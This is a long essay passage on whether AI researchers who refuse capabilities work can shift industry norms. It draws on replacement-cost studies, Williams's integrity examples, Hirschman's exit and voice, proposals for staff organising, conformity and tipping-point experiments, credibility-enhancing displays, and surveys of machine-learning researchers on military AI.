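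Azoulay and other colleagues then asked whether a star's death helps scientists who had not worked with the star. They studied 452 eminent biomedical scientists who, according to Inside Higher Ed, died between 1975 and 2003. They compared publications and funding over time in the subfields where these scientists had been active with those in similar subfields that had not lost a star. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* reports that after a star died, collaborators published less in the star's subfields and outsiders published more. Outsiders seem to have been reluctant to challenge a leader who was still alive. Even after the death, they entered only subfields that were less hostile to outside ideas.

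This partly supports the older chemist, since other people did move in, but they did not simply continue the dead scientist's programme. A famous AI researcher who abandons a line of capabilities research might likewise slow down close colleagues while making room for newcomers with a different approach, which might not be slower or safer. Sometimes others continue the old approach, as developers did with the object-recognition program YOLO after its creator, Joseph Redmon, gave up computer-vision research.

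Most researchers who refuse are not stars. Jäger and Heining, in *How Substitutable Are Workers?*, studied 34,000 unexpected deaths among workers in Germany. On average, the remaining workers' wages rose, and they became more likely to keep their jobs. If employers could immediately hire an equally good replacement, they would have no reason to pay the remaining workers more. The gains went to people in the same occupation as the worker who died. When a manager or a highly skilled worker died, pay in other occupations fell, which suggests that the others had depended on that person. A summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2017) concludes that workers are hardest to replace when their skills are specialised and few people nearby have them, and that the findings plausibly extend to people who quit.

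They apply to AI only with several adjustments. Unlike a scientist who has died, a researcher who leaves one AI company may soon be strengthening a competitor. A rich company can offer a rival's star researcher ten times the salary, which a university cannot easily do. AI companies cluster in a few cities, so specialists who would be rare elsewhere may be easier to find there. Several companies often pursue similar ideas at once, so one of them may already have the result that a refuser declined to produce.

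The comparison also cannot show whether refusal changes a norm. Colleagues do not take a death as a judgement on their work.

### Is it wrong even if someone else would do it?

George could be right to refuse even if the older chemist is right about the labour market. Williams thought that George should turn the job down, and that a utilitarian, who judges actions only by their results, would wrongly consider it obvious that he should accept. In Williams's view, each person has a special responsibility for his own actions, beyond his concern for what others will do if he does not act. George has built his life partly around his opposition to these weapons. If he must drop that opposition whenever someone less scrupulous is waiting to take his place, other people's plans decide what he does, and he loses his integrity.

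Even Williams did not think integrity always outweighs consequences. In another of his examples, a traveller called Jim finds soldiers about to shoot twenty captives, and their captain offers to free nineteen if Jim will shoot one. Williams thought Jim should probably do it. Much of the disagreement among AI researchers could depend on whether they think their own situation is more like George's or Jim's. A researcher who expects to make no difference to the danger can refuse for George's reasons, but one who believes a careless successor would make human extinction more likely may see refusal as protecting his own integrity while putting everyone else at greater risk.

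Todd gives a similar reply to Williams's, arguing that it is wrong to shoot someone even if a hitman is about to shoot them anyway. He also gives practical reasons to avoid harmful work, which can damage a person's character and reputation and encourage others to do the same.

That last reason challenges the claim that George's refusal would have no further effect. Hagendorff (2019), in *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning*, gives it as one of two objections to the phrase "someone else will". He cites studies suggesting that people imitate both good and bad moral behaviour. A scientist who declines to pursue a question may therefore lead others to decline too, while one who goes ahead regardless teaches them that nobody is accountable. His other objection is that big breakthroughs are not inevitable, so the claim should be only that others might do it "with a certain likelihood".

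Imitation could matter more than the lost labour. If each refusal leads on average to m more, and each of those to m more, the total is 1 + m + m² and so on, which equals 1/(1 − m) when m is below 1. The total is 1.25 refusals at m = 0.2 and 2 at m = 0.5. If m is 1 or above, refusals keep spreading until the group runs out of people who might join. A public refuser can therefore hope for imitators, in addition to giving the older chemist Williams's argument or pointing to the fraction of one worker's labour that is lost. Quiet abstention keeps m close to zero, which leaves only those last two answers.

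Hagendorff's own examples show how uncertain that hope is. The developers of DeepNude, software that turned photographs of women into fake nudes, stopped selling it soon after its release, but people could still use it through other websites. Hagendorff would restrict only very specific applications, and he thinks restricting basic machine learning research is misguided because the results have countless uses. Capabilities research at a frontier company is mostly of this general kind. Colleagues there can plausibly connect their work with medicine or education, so it is harder for a refuser to persuade them to give it up than to persuade them not to build DeepNude.

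Companies also use the replacement argument, saying that stopping would be pointless because a competitor would build the same thing. *A frontier AI company should shut down*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, responds with a scenario in which a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars announces that its product might cause human extinction and closes down. Competitors could hire its staff and take over its customers, but governments would find such a warning hard to ignore. No frontier company has tried this, but the scenario at least shows that a company's warning can be very hard to replace even when competitors can take over its work.

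### Who is left after the objectors go

*Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), by the economist Albert Hirschman, is about what people do when an organisation gets worse. They can leave, which Hirschman calls exit, or complain and try to change it, which he calls voice. He became interested in the subject because of the Nigerian railways, which performed badly for years despite competition from lorries. Competition failed to improve them because the customers who cared most, and would have complained loudest, had switched to lorries, and public money cushioned the railways against the loss of their business.

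The possibility of exit can also make voice more effective, because managers pay more attention to somebody who might leave. Loyalty, Hirschman's term for an attachment to the organisation, helps by keeping people there long enough to complain. But their complaints lose much of their force if managers are sure they will never leave.

When an organisation's product affects everyone, leaving the organisation doesn't let a person escape the product. An engineer who resigns because her company's models might kill people will still live in a world with those models. Hirschman thought that the real choice for such a person is whether to object from inside or outside. He also saw how easily she could talk herself into staying, because the worse the organisation becomes, the more it seems to need somebody to prevent the worst. He had in mind American officials who privately opposed the Vietnam War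 but did not resign. Their colleagues came to expect their objections and could therefore discount them.

When objectors resign, the share of objectors in a laboratory can fall even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose 20 of a laboratory's 100 researchers object to capabilities work. Ten of them resign, and the managers replace them from a pool of candidates in which 5 per cent object. On average, the laboratory now has 10.5 objectors. To bring the share back to 20 per cent, the ten who left would each have to persuade about one current employee.

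In general, each leaver must win over 1 − p colleagues, where p is the share of objectors among the recruits. If the recruits held the same views as the original staff, the figure would be 0.8. A run of resignations may also deter other worried people from applying, which would lower p. Since p cannot go below zero, each leaver needs to win over at most one colleague.

Winning one convert each is a modest target for somebody as widely read as Coxon, but it is almost out of reach for a person who tells colleagues only that she is leaving because she wants a change. Resignations can also silence people who stay, because a smaller share of the remaining staff objects. If a researcher would speak up only when at least 15 per cent of her colleagues objected, and she knew how many did, she would have spoken before the resignations but not after them.

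However, if the ten who left keep working in AI elsewhere, the share of objectors among all AI researchers stays the same, and the ten may speak more freely than before. Resignations can therefore weaken a norm inside a frontier company while preserving or even strengthening it among researchers in general. But the training happens inside the company, so people who agree about the danger still disagree about leaving.

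### Stay, leave or organise

Coxon urged other researchers to consider what the next few years would feel like (Fortune, 2026). Anyone who does this and shares his fears has to decide where an objector is most useful.

People who want objectors to stay rely heavily on the composition effect. They argue that when a worried researcher leaves, the replacement will be slightly less able and much less concerned about risk. In their view, capabilities researchers are more likely to take the worry seriously if they eat lunch with someone who is worried than if they talk only to each other. If all the worried staff had left years ago, the companies might now be hiding their models' misbehaviour instead of disclosing it, and might be less willing to accept regulation or a pause. They also point out that safety and capabilities work overlap, so a researcher who refuses everything that might make models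 more useful could have very little safety research left to do.

Their opponents reply that this argument compares staying with doing nothing, when a person who leaves can spend the same effort campaigning, advising legislators or doing research that doesn't need the company's approval. Both sides cite RLHF, one as proof that safety research cannot avoid improving models and the other as proof that people who joined for the sake of safety sped up the race.

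The case for staying is hard to reconcile with the replacement argument, though some people use both. If a company can replace a researcher within weeks, its managers have little reason to listen when she objects. If they do have to listen, her refusal would probably hurt the company. An easily replaced researcher could still influence colleagues through friendship or good arguments, but that is a reason to stay only if she actually raises her objections with them.

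Some people plan to stay silent until they see an emergency, then alert the public. *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that new recruits are unlikely to manage this. Companies know that staff may leak, so they will probably share the most alarming information only with senior researchers, and restrict it further as the stakes rise. Some current employees say in private that they would blow the whistle, and a newcomer is unlikely to see more than they do. The post also warns that a whistleblower gets only one chance and needs a clear sign of danger. Dangers that build gradually may never provide one. Meanwhile, the employee's silence adds to pluralistic ignorance.

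A less drastic proposal is that employees keep their jobs but say publicly that they would prefer the whole industry to stop. Supporters argue that politicians look to safety researchers for signs of danger, and that cheerful interviews about technical progress give them the wrong impression. A researcher could say in one sentence that she thinks the race is reckless, then discuss her work. Sceptics inside the companies answer that famous scientists have already issued such warnings and that a few dozen employees would add little. They also expect that an employee who embarrassed her company would lose some influence and her permission to speak to journalists. They think a memo to colleagues would achieve more. Some of them also oppose a ban, so their silence doesn't mean they are afraid to speak.

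The memo has advantages for changing what researchers expect of each other. It reaches the colleagues whose opinions make up the norm, and they can reply that they agree. An interview reaches more people, but most of them will never have to decide whether to train a model. However, a memo leaves researchers at other companies as isolated as before, and the author's employer can remove it.

Other critics want people to treat capabilities work as shameful, which is harsher than resigning or giving interviews. A talented graduate who joined a frontier company would then feel embarrassed instead of proud. These critics argue that friends who warn that a company may kill everyone, then congratulate someone on joining it, do not seem to believe their own warning. Bicchieri's definition gives their approach some support, since a norm depends partly on people expecting others to hold a breach against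 them.

The difficulty with stigma is that researchers care more about some people's disapproval than others'. A researcher whose friends all work at AI companies may hardly notice that strangers on a forum despise him. Opponents of stigma add that people stop listening once someone calls them evil, and that the accusation prevents small changes of mind. Some try to avoid this by condemning the work rather than the person. Stigma could also produce the worst form of the composition effect, driving out objectors and leaving everyone else in place, because the researchers most likely to feel ashamed are those who already have doubts.

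In November 2026 Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, discussed a third possibility, that employees who stay can organise. An earlier argument about quitting had not settled the matter, but it had put him in touch with organisers on both sides. He mentions one existing group, the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, and argues that researchers do not need a formally recognised union. American labour law protects "concerted activity", which can be as few as two workers acting together. Employers may not dismiss people for belonging to such a group or for striking over working conditions.

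Alexander thinks that their scarcity gives these researchers more power than the law does. A café chain can replace its baristas, but an AI company would want to negotiate if a dozen of its top researchers threatened to leave. In the formula, he is assuming a very low s. He also thinks that many safety demands are also workplace demands. If AI systems learn to improve themselves, they will take over the jobs of AI researchers, so the issue could attract colleagues who don't fear extinction. Employees could also press for whistleblower protections, or for a date by which independent evaluators must have the same access as staff.

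Alexander's most ambitious idea directly answers the replacement argument. Suppose OpenAI's managers want to build a model whose design makes it harder to monitor, and say that Anthropic will build it if they don't. OpenAI's employees could ask the employees' group at Anthropic whether it would strike if Anthropic tried to build the model. If the group agreed, each company would know that refusing did not give the other an advantage. Alexander admits that Meta or DeepSeek could still go ahead, but he hopes governments could build on the agreement. He also concedes that this particular deal might be on the edge of legality.

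The legal protection has other gaps. A company can fire employees who strike over a safety question unconnected with their working conditions, and it may hire permanent replacements even during a protected strike. American law also excludes supervisors from most of these protections, and many senior researchers manage other people. Staff in London or Beijing work under different laws. Alexander answers that dismissing dozens of researchers would ruin the company whatever the law allowed, but this is convincing only if the strikers are as hard to replace as he believes.

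Organising also depends on how many objectors remain. The laboratory with 20 objectors could supply Alexander's dozen, but if ten of them resigned, the organisers would have to recruit people who do not yet object. Objectors who have decided to leave can still bargain first. Alexander reports that some contacts recommend Psst, a non-profit that gives legal help to technology workers. They also point out that an employee can threaten to resign unless the company makes a particular change. If the company refuses, they advise leaving as publicly as possible, as Coxon did.

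Alexander warns that if an employee complains internally and later leaks the same complaint to the press, the company can easily guess who did it. He urges researchers to decide soon, because AI systems could begin to make them obsolete in 2027. If that happened, a company could respond to a refusal without finding another person willing to do the work.

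## Experiments on dissent, example and tipping points

A refusal can influence colleagues even if the company can replace everyone who refuses. Real resignations are a poor guide to how much influence a refusal has, because everyone involved may be reacting to the same alarming event. Experimenters can avoid this problem by choosing who dissents or by controlling the penalty for dissenting. Most of their participants are students or online volunteers, and the tasks are simple, such as agreeing on a name for a face.

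### What one ally does

In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked college students which of three lines was as long as a fourth. The others in each student's group secretly worked for Asch, and on most rounds they all gave the same wrong answer. *Opinions and Social Pressure* (1955) reports that 123 students went along with the majority on 36.8 per cent of those rounds, although people who judged the lines alone almost never made a mistake. When Asch told one of his assistants to answer correctly, the students gave the majority's wrong answer only about a quarter as often.

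Students also resisted the majority more when one assistant chose a line that was further from the correct length than the majority's choice, so breaking the unanimity helped even when the dissenter was wrong. A researcher who objects to capabilities work for religious reasons may therefore make it easier for colleagues to object for their own reasons, even if his don't persuade them.

Asch also tested what happened when the student lost the ally partway through. The student's errors rose sharply if the ally joined the majority, but rose less if the ally left the room, saying he had an appointment. This is mildly encouraging for people who resign, though they may have been gone for months rather than the few minutes Asch tested.

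In *The power of social influence*, Franzen and Mader (2023) repeated Asch's conformity experiment and found an error rate of 33 per cent. Paying participants for correct answers reduced conformity, but the error rate was still 25 per cent. These payments rewarded people for saying what they saw, whereas pay at an AI company usually rewards them for continuing the work.

Because the students already knew the right answer and only had to say it aloud, the experiment is better evidence about objecting in a meeting than about giving up a job. It also matters who is listening. *Incentives for Conformity and Anticonformity* (Dvorak, Fischbacher and Schmelz, 2020) shows in a theoretical model that people have a reason to conform when others may punish them and a reason to stand out when others may reward them. An employee whose manager dislikes objections but whose friends admire them has both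 reasons.

### A committed quarter

One ally can be enough for a person to speak up, but changing what a whole group does usually takes more people. Before 2018, estimates of how many, based on computer simulations and observation, ranged from 10 to 40 per cent of the group. Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) tested this directly in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*.

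The experiment had 194 participants, recruited online and split into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round the computer paired the members of a group at random and showed both partners the same picture of a face. Both typed a name for it. Each player gained 10 cents if the names matched and lost 10 cents if they did not. Players saw what their partner had typed but did not know who the partner was or how large the group was. Every group soon settled on one name.

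Then some players who worked for the researchers began typing a different name and kept typing it until the game ended. In five groups these committed players made up less than 25 per cent of the group, and on average only 6 per cent of the other players were using the new name by the last round. In the other five groups the committed players made up between 25 and 31 per cent, and at least 72 per cent of the others switched to the new name. In one pair of groups, a single extra committed player made the difference between failure and success.

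The largest minority that failed was 21 per cent and the smallest that succeeded was 25 per cent. Ten groups are too few to show where the boundary lies between those figures, and Centola and colleagues warn that they do not expect 25 per cent to hold for conventions in general. People who want social change often overlook the warning. Özden (2024), in *Social tipping points are probably overrated*, describes activists using the idea of tipping points to keep up morale when progress is slow.

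### Why the share moves

A committed quarter of a group can change its convention because people judge what is normal from the few others they happen to meet. In the model that the researchers fitted to their data, each player remembers the last 12 partners and types whichever name most of them used. Suppose that 25 per cent of players are committed to the new name and nobody else uses it yet. There is then about a 1.4 per cent chance that more than half of a player's last 12 partners used the new name. If only 15 per cent are committed, the chance is about 0.07 per cent. Players who happen to meet mostly the new name switch to it, which makes others slightly more likely to switch too. Below the tipping point, these players switch back before enough others join them.

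An old convention is harder to overturn when players remember more partners, because a run of unusual partners has less effect on someone who remembers many ordinary ones. Centola and colleagues calculated that if players remembered 100 partners, the committed minority would have to reach 40 per cent of the group to overturn the convention. The chance that most of a player's last 100 partners used the new name is practically zero with a committed minority of 25 per cent, and about 1.7 per cent with a minority of 40 per cent. The second figure is close to the chance with a minority of 25 per cent and a memory of 12 partners.

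If the comparison holds for research, a committed group of refusers would influence doctoral students more easily than it would influence researchers whose colleagues have been building larger models for fifteen years.

The share also depends on how much people gain from each option. Suppose each player earns 1 when two players match on the old name and 2 when they match on the new one. A player who has met the old name in 60 per cent of recent rounds can expect to earn 0.6 by using it again and 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 by using the new one, so she switches while most people still use the old name. In simulations, a committed minority of less than 10 per cent was then enough. If matching on the old name earns twice as much instead, a player switches only after meeting the new one more than two-thirds of the time. A committed minority could still win in the simulations, but it had to be larger.

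These figures all assume that everyone else responds to what others do. Rasooly and Rozzi (2022), in *Masks, cameras and social pressure*, varied the share of people around a participant taking a particular action. They found that personal tipping points differed widely and that a substantial share of people acted, or didn't act, regardless of what others did. Some engineers would probably keep building models even if half their team stopped, and a few would stop even if nobody else did.

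### Groups that stay with a norm nobody wants

The committed players in the naming game worked for the researchers and had nothing to lose. In *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments* (2020, final version 2021), Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler designed a game in which anyone who went first did so at their own expense.

The participants were 1,020 students at the University of California, San Diego, in 54 groups, most of them of 20 people. In each round the computer paired them at random, and each chose blue or green. At first everyone earned more from blue, and every group settled on it. Then, in each round, any player who still preferred blue had a 10 per cent chance of coming to prefer green, so eventually nearly everyone would have been better off if the whole group had switched to green.

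When two players chose different colours, each paid a penalty that grew with the number of people in the group choosing the other colour. The first person to choose green therefore paid the most. Everyone knew how preferences were changing, so pluralistic ignorance cannot explain why a group stayed with blue.

The researchers worked out a formula for each player's threshold, as a share of the others in the group:

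f = 0.5 − 0.5(1 + γ)b/p

Here b is what she gains from her preferred colour, p is the largest possible penalty, and γ is the number of rounds by which she thinks her own switch will bring forward the group's. The group's tipping threshold is the value of f when γ = 0, because once that share has switched, even someone who thinks her own switch will make no difference has a reason to follow.

In the basic version of the game, the tipping threshold was 43 per cent, which means b was only 0.14 of p. A player would go first only if she believed that doing so would bring the change forward by about six rounds. When the researchers raised the benefit of green, the threshold fell to 30 per cent, and a player needed to believe she would bring the change forward by only a round and a half.

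| Version of the game | Tipping threshold | Groups that changed to green |
|---|---|---|
| Basic version | 43% | 0 of 6 |
| Larger benefit from green | 30% | 6 of 6 |
| Smaller penalty for a mismatch | 23% | 5 of 6 |
| Players set the penalty themselves | 40% on average | 1 of 6 |
| A poll of preferences in round 14 | 43% | 5 of 6 |
| Information about preferences in other groups | 43% | 4 of 6 |
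| Groups of 10 instead of 20 | 43% | 3 of 6 |
| A reward for the first to adopt the colour that won | 43% | 3 of 6 |
| Instant news of what others chose | 43% | 1 of 6 |

*Social tipping points and forecasting norm change*, a VoxEU column by the same researchers, reports that the share choosing green never exceeded 20 per cent in any group in the basic version. Each version had only six groups, so the difference between three successes and four means little, but the gap between none and six is hard to attribute to chance. The column counts ten successes out of twelve for the poll and the information about preferences combined, while the earlier paper counts nine.

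The most discouraging result came from the version in which players set the penalty themselves. They could have set a low penalty for being different, but they raised it over time. Those who still preferred blue wanted to deter people from leaving it. Many who already preferred green raised the penalty too, to avoid the losses of a period when the group was evenly split between the two colours. Players were especially likely to raise it after losing a lot to a mismatch. A research team could behave the same way. Someone who shares a refuser's doubts may still be angry with him for upsetting the schedule, and may make the next refusal harder.

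Most groups changed after a poll that let players say which colour they preferred without having to choose it in the game. But when players could instantly see other people's choices, those who might have switched first saw how few had moved, and they made fewer attempts than in the basic version. This supports the worry that a low running total of pledges to stop work would put people off. A survey in which most employees say they would prefer a slower pace could have the opposite effect.

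Rewarding the pioneers produced more of them in every group, but only half of the groups changed. The reward motivated people who were nearly willing to go first, but not the more cautious players who needed to follow them. Prizes or well-funded fellowships for researchers who resign might have the same limitation.

The pioneers were more tolerant of risk than other players and disliked conformity more. Men and women were equally likely to be pioneers. Most pioneers lost money by taking that role. Even in groups that did change, the large majority of them would have earned more if everyone had chosen blue throughout. A successful change wasn't always good for the group either. The groups of ten had the lowest average earnings of all because their transitions took so long.

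The threshold model correctly predicted the outcome in 23 of the 24 groups in which the researchers varied benefits and penalties or let players set them. The researchers estimated two of the model's parameters from the same experiment, which weakens this evidence. But the model also did well when they fitted it to some groups and tested it on others, and it correctly predicted the outcome in all ten groups in the naming game.

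In these games everyone wants to match everyone else, which makes change easier than it often is outside the laboratory. *Policy to activate cultural change to amplify policy* (Efferson, 2021), a commentary on the experiment, gives a pure example from Sweden, where drivers didn't care which side of the road they used as long as everyone used the same one. On 3 September 1967, they stopped at 4.50 in the morning, moved across the road, and from 5.00 drove on the right.

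Efferson contrasts this with face masks in a pandemic, which some people wear to show which group they belong to and others refuse for the same reason. There may then be no tipping point, and persuading one side can make the other more resistant. AI research is partly like this. If refusing to work on capabilities became a sign of belonging to the group worried about extinction, colleagues who think such worries silly might take pride in continuing that work.

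### Deeds and words

The players in these games could see what others chose, but nobody could explain a choice. Someone who refuses to work on AI capabilities can let others see the refusal, explain it, or do both. The theory of credibility-enhancing displays, from the study of cultural evolution, treats an advocate's actions as costly signals of his beliefs. In the standard example, a man who claims that a mushroom is safe to eat is more convincing once he has eaten it.

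Kraft-Todd, Bollinger and colleagues tested the theory in *Credibility-enhancing displays promote the provision of non-normative public goods* (2018), using a campaign to promote solar panels in Connecticut. A volunteer organiser in each town urged neighbours to install panels, which only 0.3 per cent of American households had at the time. About a third of the organisers installed panels through the programme themselves. Across 58 towns with 1.4 million residents in total, these organisers recruited 62.8 per cent more households than the others.

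Keen organisers might both buy panels and campaign harder, which would produce the same gap. To address this, the researchers made use of the fact that some organisers' roofs were too shady or the wrong shape for panels. A shady roof should not affect how hard someone campaigns, so it works a little like a coin toss for who can install. This analysis also found that organisers who installed recruited more neighbours.

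The researchers then ran three experiments online. In the first, 200 people read the same appeal from an organiser, but half learned that he had installed panels and half that he had not. They rated how likely they would be to install panels themselves on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 5.06 among those who learned he had installed panels and 3.97 among the others. The difference was 0.75 of a standard deviation, which is large for an experiment of this kind.

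The second experiment, with 399 people, separated what the organiser did from what he believed. Participants also imagined overhearing him tell somebody in confidence what he really thought of solar panels. This table gives their average willingness to install panels. The researchers report the two exact figures. The two approximate ones are calculated from the other averages they report, assuming the groups were of equal size.

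| The organiser | Privately thinks panels are worthwhile | Privately thinks they are not |
|---|---|---|
| Installed panels | About 5.5 | 2.46 |
| Did not install panels | 4.89 | About 2.3 |

The organiser's opinion of solar panels mattered far more than whether he had installed them. An organiser who believed in panels but had none was about twice as persuasive as one who had them on his roof but privately thought them a waste of money. Installing panels worked mainly because it convinced people that the organiser meant what he said, so it added little once they knew his real opinion from another source.

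A third experiment, with 1,206 people, tested four habits that were even rarer or less widely approved of than having solar panels. They included buying only second-hand goods and wearing a mask in public when ill, which was unusual in America before 2020. Advocates who followed their own advice were again more persuasive, but the effect was less than half as large, at 0.33 standard deviations.

A researcher who calls capabilities work dangerous but keeps doing it resembles the organiser without panels in these experiments, while one who also stops resembles the organiser who installed them. Every organiser made an appeal, so the experiments do not directly test the effect of abstaining quietly. The closest case is the organiser who installed panels but did not believe in them, because colleagues can see that a quiet abstainer has stopped but see no conviction behind it.

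The solar results also suggest that public objectors do not all need to make the same sacrifice. Colleagues who have worked with a refuser for years and heard her talk about the danger may already be sure that she is sincere, while strangers have less evidence of it. A large sacrifice should therefore do more to persuade the wider profession than to persuade her own team.

In *Self- and Social Signaling*, Bollinger, Gillingham and Kirkpatrick use differences in how visible solar panels would be on Californian houses to separate people's wish to show something to others from their wish to prove something to themselves. A researcher who quietly refuses to work on AI capabilities can satisfy only the second wish.

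People who warn about AI are often accused of contributing to what they condemn, and climate researchers face a similar charge. Attari, Krantz and Weber (2016), in *Statements about climate researchers' carbon footprints affect their credibility and the impact of their advice*, had online participants read about a climate researcher who offers tips for saving energy. Participants found the researcher much less credible and were less inclined to follow the advice when the description said the researcher had a large carbon footprint. This held whether or not they thought climate change was important.

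The same researchers reported in 2019 that a speaker's large carbon footprint also reduced support for the public policies the speaker recommended. Support fell much less if the speaker had since cut that footprint. A researcher who spent years making models more powerful may therefore still be believed after stopping, although cutting one's energy use is easier to verify than giving up a line of research.

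This seems to conflict with the second solar experiment, where an organiser's failure to act on his own advice made little difference. The results probably differ because participants had overheard the solar organiser's private opinion, but had to judge the climate researcher's sincerity from the footprint. Similarly, when safety researchers warn about AI while working for the companies that build it, the public has to judge their sincerity from what they do.

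In *A Counter-Narrative to Carbon Supremacy* (2017), Steve Westlake surveyed people about acquaintances who had given up flying because of climate change. About half of those who knew such a person said they flew less because of that example. Respondents had to know why the person had stopped, so the survey did not count people who gave up flying without telling them the reason.

Giving up flying is closer to refusing capabilities work than installing solar panels is, because it means going without something that most of one's peers enjoy. But the evidence is weaker, because people who care about the climate are more likely both to have friends who do not fly and to answer a survey about them, and because it is hard for people to know why they took fewer flights. The true effect could be well below half.

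### Resentment of the person who refuses

The same action can make an advocate more believable but less likeable. In *The Rejection of Moral Rebels* (2008), Monin, Sawyer and Marquez asked some participants to give a speech against their own views, then told them about another person who had refused on principle. Those who had given the speech disliked the refuser, but observers who had not been asked to give one preferred the refuser to someone who had complied.

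In a second experiment, which used a task with a racist premise, people who had gone along with the task again disliked somebody who refused it, while people who only watched did not. A third traced the dislike to the expectation that the refuser would look down on those who had complied. In a fourth, participants who first wrote about a trait or value important to them did not resent the refuser, presumably because they felt less need to defend themselves.

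Reactions to a resignation divide along the same line. Members of the public, who have never trained a frontier model, can admire someone who gives up a fortune rather than train another. Colleagues who have trained one may feel accused even if he criticizes no one. A refuser can therefore be popular with millions of readers but disliked by the few hundred people whose expectations make up the norm. Public praise may deepen that dislike if it comes with contempt for those who stayed.

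This is a problem for people who want to make capabilities work shameful. Shame may deter students who have not yet taken a job, since they have nothing to defend, but it gives people already doing the work a reason to dislike whoever reproaches them. If the fourth experiment is a guide, colleagues are more likely to listen to a refuser who tells them that he did the same work for years and understands why they stay, because he does not threaten their good opinion of themselves.

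A refuser may still persuade people who dislike them. Someone can resent a colleague's resignation and still be thinking about it months later. The participants rated how they felt about the refuser, but the experiments did not follow them for months to see whether any of them later refused something similar.

An example can also put people off if it is expensive to follow. *Tipping pro-environmental norm diffusion at scale* (2021) uses a threshold model to argue that the same intervention can tip a population, do very little or provoke a backlash. Tipping is more likely when the new behaviour is cheap and many people are uncomfortable being better off than others, and less likely when it is expensive and people mostly mind being worse off. An engineer who stays while a friend gives up shares might feel guilty about keeping his own, or he might equally decide to keep them because he doesn't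 want to be the poorer of the two.

### Telling people that a minority is growing

Few people refuse capabilities work, and saying so can lead others to conclude that refusing is abnormal. Sparkman and Walton (2017) tested a way to avoid this kind of effect in *Dynamic Norms Promote Sustainable Behavior, Even if It Is Counternormative*. They gave café customers one of two messages. One said that 30 per cent of Americans make an effort to limit how much meat they eat. The other said that in recent years 30 per cent had started to make that effort. Customers who read the second message were twice as likely to order a lunch without meat.

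In related online experiments, participants who read about a trend expected people to eat less meat in future and inferred that the matter was important to others. The first effect resembles that of expectations in Kuran's account of revolutions.

The effect is not reliable. Aldoh, Sparks and Harris (2021), in *Dynamic Norms and Food Choice*, found that information about a growing minority did not increase people's motivation to eat less meat. Lunch is also an easy choice to change, because someone who regrets a meatless meal can order meat the next day.

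In AI, a message that a growing minority is refusing capabilities work must also be true. Showing a trend takes at least two counts, and people who abstain quietly are missing from both. If thirty researchers at a company turned down capabilities projects last year and sixty did this year, but all of them told their managers they were busy, nobody could honestly report that the number had doubled. Colleagues could learn that the minority is growing only by counting the people who refuse publicly.

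### From the laboratory to an AI company

The most obvious difference is the amount of money at stake. Players in the naming game risked 10 cents a round, while a researcher may risk shares worth millions of dollars. But the size of the loss is only part of the problem, because even a large loss could disappear once enough people had switched. In the colour game, the penalty for choosing green fell as more players chose it, and eventually the players who stayed with blue were penalised instead. Some penalties for refusing capabilities work, such as colleagues' disapproval or a manager's suspicion, should likewise fade as refusing becomes common.

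A researcher who gives up shares by refusing does not get them back when others refuse too. If she values doing work she approves of at 2, and the greatest social penalty for being alone is 10, the formula gives a tipping threshold of 40 per cent. If she also loses 5 in pay whatever her colleagues do, her net benefit is −3, and the threshold rises to 65 per cent. If she loses 13, it rises above 100 per cent, and she has no reason to follow even if everyone else has refused. Experiments in which the only penalty for dissent is social will therefore make norms look easier to change than they are in a highly paid profession.

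An employer can therefore prevent tipping with money, without punishing anyone. Funds that pay researchers who leave, or safety jobs at comparable salaries, would make tipping easier by reducing the financial cost of refusing, which does not fall as more colleagues refuse.

Competition between companies is a second difference. In both games, a player gained by doing what others did. This is realistic within a team, where people who refuse a project alone make work awkward for themselves and their colleagues. But a laboratory that carries on while its rivals stop may gain a lead, so its managers have an incentive not to do what their rivals do. The experiments are therefore better evidence about whether refusal spreads within a team than about whether it spreads between companies.

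The committed players in the naming game also met the other players round after round and used the new name every time. Someone who resigns publicly objects once, vividly, and then stops meeting colleagues at work. An employee who stays, turns down capabilities projects and tells people why is much more like a committed player, if the company lets her stay.

A researcher who refuses capabilities work also has an advantage over the committed players in the naming game, who did not know whom they were paired with and could not explain why they preferred one name. She can choose the colleague most likely to listen, and she can answer his objections. But her manager also knows who she is and can move her to another building.

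The poll would probably be the easiest finding to apply. In an anonymous survey of staff, nobody has to speak up first, and if the results showed widespread doubt, they would remove one reason for silence. In the experiment, however, most players already preferred green when the researchers asked them. If most of a company's staff were content, a survey would show that instead, and the few objectors would learn that they were a small minority.

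The solar experiments may apply less well to AI researchers. Most people cannot easily judge whether solar panels are worth the money, so they rely on what a trusted neighbour seems to believe. AI researchers have their own opinions about AI, so they may be sure that a colleague who resigned was sincere and still think he misjudged the danger. But they also know better than any outsider what he gave up and how hard the job was to get.

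## Surveys: what AI researchers say they would refuse

Saying in a survey that you would resign is weaker evidence than resigning, because it involves no sacrifice like the one the pioneers in the colour game made by going first. But surveys gather answers from AI researchers themselves, and they can include people who refuse quietly and leave no other record.

### Weapons and defence work

Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, for *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021). They emailed 3,030 people in September and October 2019, and 524 (17 per cent) completed at least part of the questionnaire.

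The survey asked whether respondents would support or oppose other researchers in their country working on certain military uses of AI. Each respondent saw two of the three uses in the table. Those who opposed work on a use then said what they would do if their own organisation decided to work on it.

| Military use | Strongly oppose | Average answer, from −2 (strongly oppose) to 2 (strongly support) | Opponents who would do nothing |
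|---|---|---|---|
| Lethal autonomous weapons | 58% | −1.3 | Under 1% |
| Surveillance for intelligence agencies | 20% | −0.3 | 4% |
| Logistics | 6% | 0.5 | 8% |

Of those who opposed work on lethal autonomous weapons, 75 per cent would avoid it themselves and 42 per cent would resign or threaten to. The latter group made up 31 per cent of all respondents, which implies that about 74 per cent of respondents opposed the work (31 divided by 0.42) and roughly 55 per cent would avoid it. Less than half as many, 25 per cent of all respondents, would speak out in the media or online. Few planned to be completely silent, since most opponents would also complain to a superior and sign a petition.

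"Resign or threaten to resign" combines two acts with very different consequences, because a researcher who only threatens to leave can change her mind and keep her salary.

The 58 per cent objected to other people doing the work, which is closer to a norm than personal reluctance is. But they objected to a particular use of AI. General capabilities research may help with both weapons and logistics, and only 6 per cent strongly opposed work on logistics. A strong norm against building autonomous weapons could therefore exist without discouraging capabilities research at all.

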